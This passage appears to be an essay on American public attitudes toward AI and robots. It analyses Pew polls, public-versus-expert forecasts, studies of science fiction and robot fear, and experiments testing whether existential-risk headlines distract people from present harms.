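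Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017) found that many of the 4,135 American adults it surveyed that May expected driverless vehicles to become widespread within their lifetimes and robots to replace entire categories of workers. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so it would have been hasty in 2017 to dismiss the expectation about driverless vehicles as sensationalism.

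### Polls from 2026

In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 American adults to say in their own words what they think of when they think of AI (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). About three in ten named chatbots in general or a particular brand. Only 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, such as *The Terminator*. This isn't directly comparable with the 25% in Britain, because the country and the question were different. But chatbot use among American adults has risen from 33% in 2024 to 49%, and a tool that people use every week probably shapes their idea of AI more than a film does.

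Familiarity with AI hasn't made people like it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of adults thought AI would have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. Most (63%) said AI was advancing too quickly, and 71% expected it to make their personal information less secure.

Pew has also asked nearly every year how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives the latest answers, from 3,488 adults in late June 2026:

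| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally both | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all of the increase in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and in May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a public statement about the risk of extinction, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. Concern has hardly changed since, even though company heads have begun to say that the singularity is here. This is only weak evidence against the idea that singularity talk drives public worry, because other news could have reduced concern over the same period.

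The share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, and it was still rising after concern among older groups had levelled off. Adults under 50 are also about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), so it is hard to attribute the rise to young people knowing AI only from films.

Jobs are a more likely explanation. In the June 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Young workers are also the group whose employment has fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI, so many of them may be basing their forecast on their own search for work. That forecast could still be wrong, but people can reach it without hearing stories about a singularity.

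### Where the public and experts disagree

If experts are usually right, one way to look for false beliefs is to ask the public and experts the same questions. Pew did this in 2024 with about 5,400 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts. Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* (2025) gives the results:

| Expectation for the next 20 years | Public | Experts |
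|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the United States will be positive | 17% | 56% |
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 17% | 74% |
| AI is likely to cause major harm to humans | 35% | 20% |
| There will be fewer jobs overall | 64% | 39% |
| There will be fewer jobs for cashiers | 73% | 73% |
| There will be fewer jobs for truck drivers | 33% | 62% |
| There will be fewer jobs for lawyers | 23% | 38% |

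The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI in general, but it doesn't consistently think that AI is more powerful. Experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect machines to take truck-driving jobs, which are the jobs in the table closest to robotics. The public was also much less likely to expect gains in productivity. In the February 2026 survey, 30% of all adults, or about 61% of chatbot users, said that chatbots help their own productivity. If hype had misled the public about AI's abilities, we would expect the public to predict larger effects than experts do.

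The question closest to the singularity was whether AI will think on its own. Forty percent of the public believed that it would within 20 years, while 48% of experts called it unlikely. The public's answer might reflect a false belief from science fiction, or a looser meaning of "think", which is one of Minsky's "suitcase words", words that carry several meanings. Someone who has watched a chatbot plan a holiday may mean something modest by it.

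Expert forecasting panels have repeatedly underestimated AI, so the public's greater readiness to expect dramatic change isn't obviously the worse guess. Some of the questions also involve value judgments. Whether AI will be good for the country depends partly on who gets the money and whose jobs disappear, and technical knowledge doesn't settle what outcome would be fair.

The expert figure also depends on the group's gender mix. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of them were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%. Most of the gap with the public's 17% would remain, but the 56% partly reflects who becomes an AI expert, not only what informed people think.

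### Films and fear of robots

Even where people are mistaken or afraid, something other than singularity stories may be the cause. In the Chapman data, people who watched more science fiction were slightly more afraid of robots and AI. The correlation was 0.06, and the square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two things have in common:

$$r^2=0.06^2=0.0036$$

Science fiction therefore accounts for less than half a percent of the differences in fear of robots. The survey question was also broad, covering fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies as well as science fiction. Fear of robots correlated much more strongly with fear of drones (0.36), loneliness (0.25) and unemployment (0.23), perhaps because some people are more fearful in general.

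Other studies of films and robots have mixed results. In a 2016 survey of 379 older adults, S. Shyam Sundar and two colleagues found that those who could recall more robots from the media were less anxious about robots, especially if the robots they remembered looked human or aroused sympathy. In a 2019 study that included an online survey of 433 people, Aike Horstmann and Nicole Krämer linked experience of robots in the media to higher expectations of robots' abilities. People who knew of menacing fictional robots were also more likely to expect real robots to become a threat.

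Horstmann and Krämer's result better supports Winfield's view that fiction raises expectations beyond what robots can deliver. But all three studies only compared people at a single point in time. Someone who already finds robots impressive may watch more films about them and remember more of them. To show that films cause the expectations, researchers would have to assign people to watch different films, or follow the same people for years.

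### The headline experiments

News is easier to test this way because a headline takes seconds to read. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three experiments to find out whether stories about extinction distract people from present harms. Each participant read either nothing or one of three sets of five headlines with short introductions. The sets covered AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the sets differed in content but not tone.

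The experiments took place online in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm. In the later studies they also rated how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading about existential threats on the average rating:

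| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Only one is, the drop of 0.42 in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many makes some false alarms almost certain. If none of the effects were real, and each test had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one would be

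$$1-0.95^{69}\approx 0.97$$

After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for this, the drop in Study 2 narrowly missed statistical significance, and the effect in Study 3 was slightly positive. Averaging the two gives a drop of about 0.16 on a ten-point scale. The reported results imply a margin of error of roughly 0.2 either way, so a small distraction effect is possible but a large one is very unlikely.

People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't make readers forget about bias or lost jobs. Hoes doesn't seem to have been trying to support people who worry about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that she described their concern as "sci-fi doom" and argues that one worry about AI tends to encourage others. The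 increase of 0.18 in Study 1 fits that idea, but the smaller increase in Study 3 was not reliable after adjustment.

The same experiments provide much less evidence on whether such stories misinform. Reading about existential threats made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The stories misinformed them only if this shift moved them further from the truth, and nobody knows the true probability of a catastrophe. Researchers could test sensationalism better by giving one group a careful story about loss of control and another group an exaggerated version, then asking both groups factual questions, such as whether any AI system has yet designed its successor without human help.

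Some evidence suggests that extinction isn't a very effective subject for campaigners. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health than when it is extinction. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, see little connection between extinction and their own lives, and underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up. The last point is the reverse of Brooks's complaint about exponentialism, but both could be true, since forecasters aren't typical of their readers. Several of the paper's authors work for campaigning organizations, which gives them a reason to test honestly which messages work, but also a reason to favour the kind they plan to use.

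### Parliaments, funders and the distraction argument

A person can worry about extinction and biased software at the same time, and the rating scales in the headline experiments allowed for that. Distraction could still be a serious problem for institutions, since a parliamentary committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between the two topics. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

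Many people who study AI think the problem is real. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts said that stories about superintelligence may distract from more pressing issues. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, cites a similar argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. According to the review, Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence about individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review is right that this remains open, because interviews show what experts suspect rather than how a government spends its time.

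*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions two steps in one version of the institutional argument, that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and that the hype then distracts from present harms. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and rapid development after its release would also have made more people worry about extinction, so the talk and the investment could have grown together from a common cause. More investment also needn't mean less attention to present harms, since companies have reason to worry about failures that damage their brands.

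Testing the argument properly would take more than surveys of the public. Researchers could compare how legislators spent their time before and after a prominent extinction warning, using a country where the warning got little coverage as a control. They could also send matched briefings to legislators or research funders, half with a section on superintelligence and half without, and see which AI problems the recipients then took up.

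How public fear affects people's own choices is just as uncertain. Concern about AI rose sharply after 2022, but so did use of chatbots. Fear could still stop people from buying a home robot, which costs far more than trying a chatbot and moves around the same room as their children. In February 2026, 13% of American adults said they had a robot vacuum with AI features, but this is weak evidence of how people would respond to a robot with arms.

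### Demonstrations and long exposure

Robotics has the largest gap in the evidence. Brooks claims that people who see a machine do one thing well assume that it can do related things, and none of these polls or headline experiments tested that. An experiment would be simple because some companies now publish success rates. Researchers could show people a video of a robot completing a household task, ask how often they think it succeeds, and calculate

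$$\text{overrating}=\text{believed success rate}-\text{measured success rate}$$

The robots that Physical Intelligence tested succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. If people who watched one successful attempt guessed a success rate of 90%, they would be overestimating it by 38 percentage points, which would directly support Brooks's argument.

The same experiment could test a correction by using a label to tell half of the viewers how many attempts the robot needed, or whether a person was controlling it. The label would have worked if it lowered the average guess from 90% to 55%, but a drop to 10% would mean it had replaced one false belief with another. Roboticists who want to counter hype run this risk.

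Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight away, whereas most adults have seen stories about killer robots since childhood. Small effects might fade within a day or build up over years. Suppose each exposure raises a rating by *β*, and a fraction *f* of the effect is left when the next exposure comes. After many exposures, the total approaches

$$\frac{\beta}{1-f}$$

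The quarter-point effect they found would add up to only half a point if half of it remained each time. If 90% remained, the total would be 2.5 points, more than half the length of a five-point scale. Researchers could estimate *f*, the fraction that remains, by questioning the same participants again a few weeks later.
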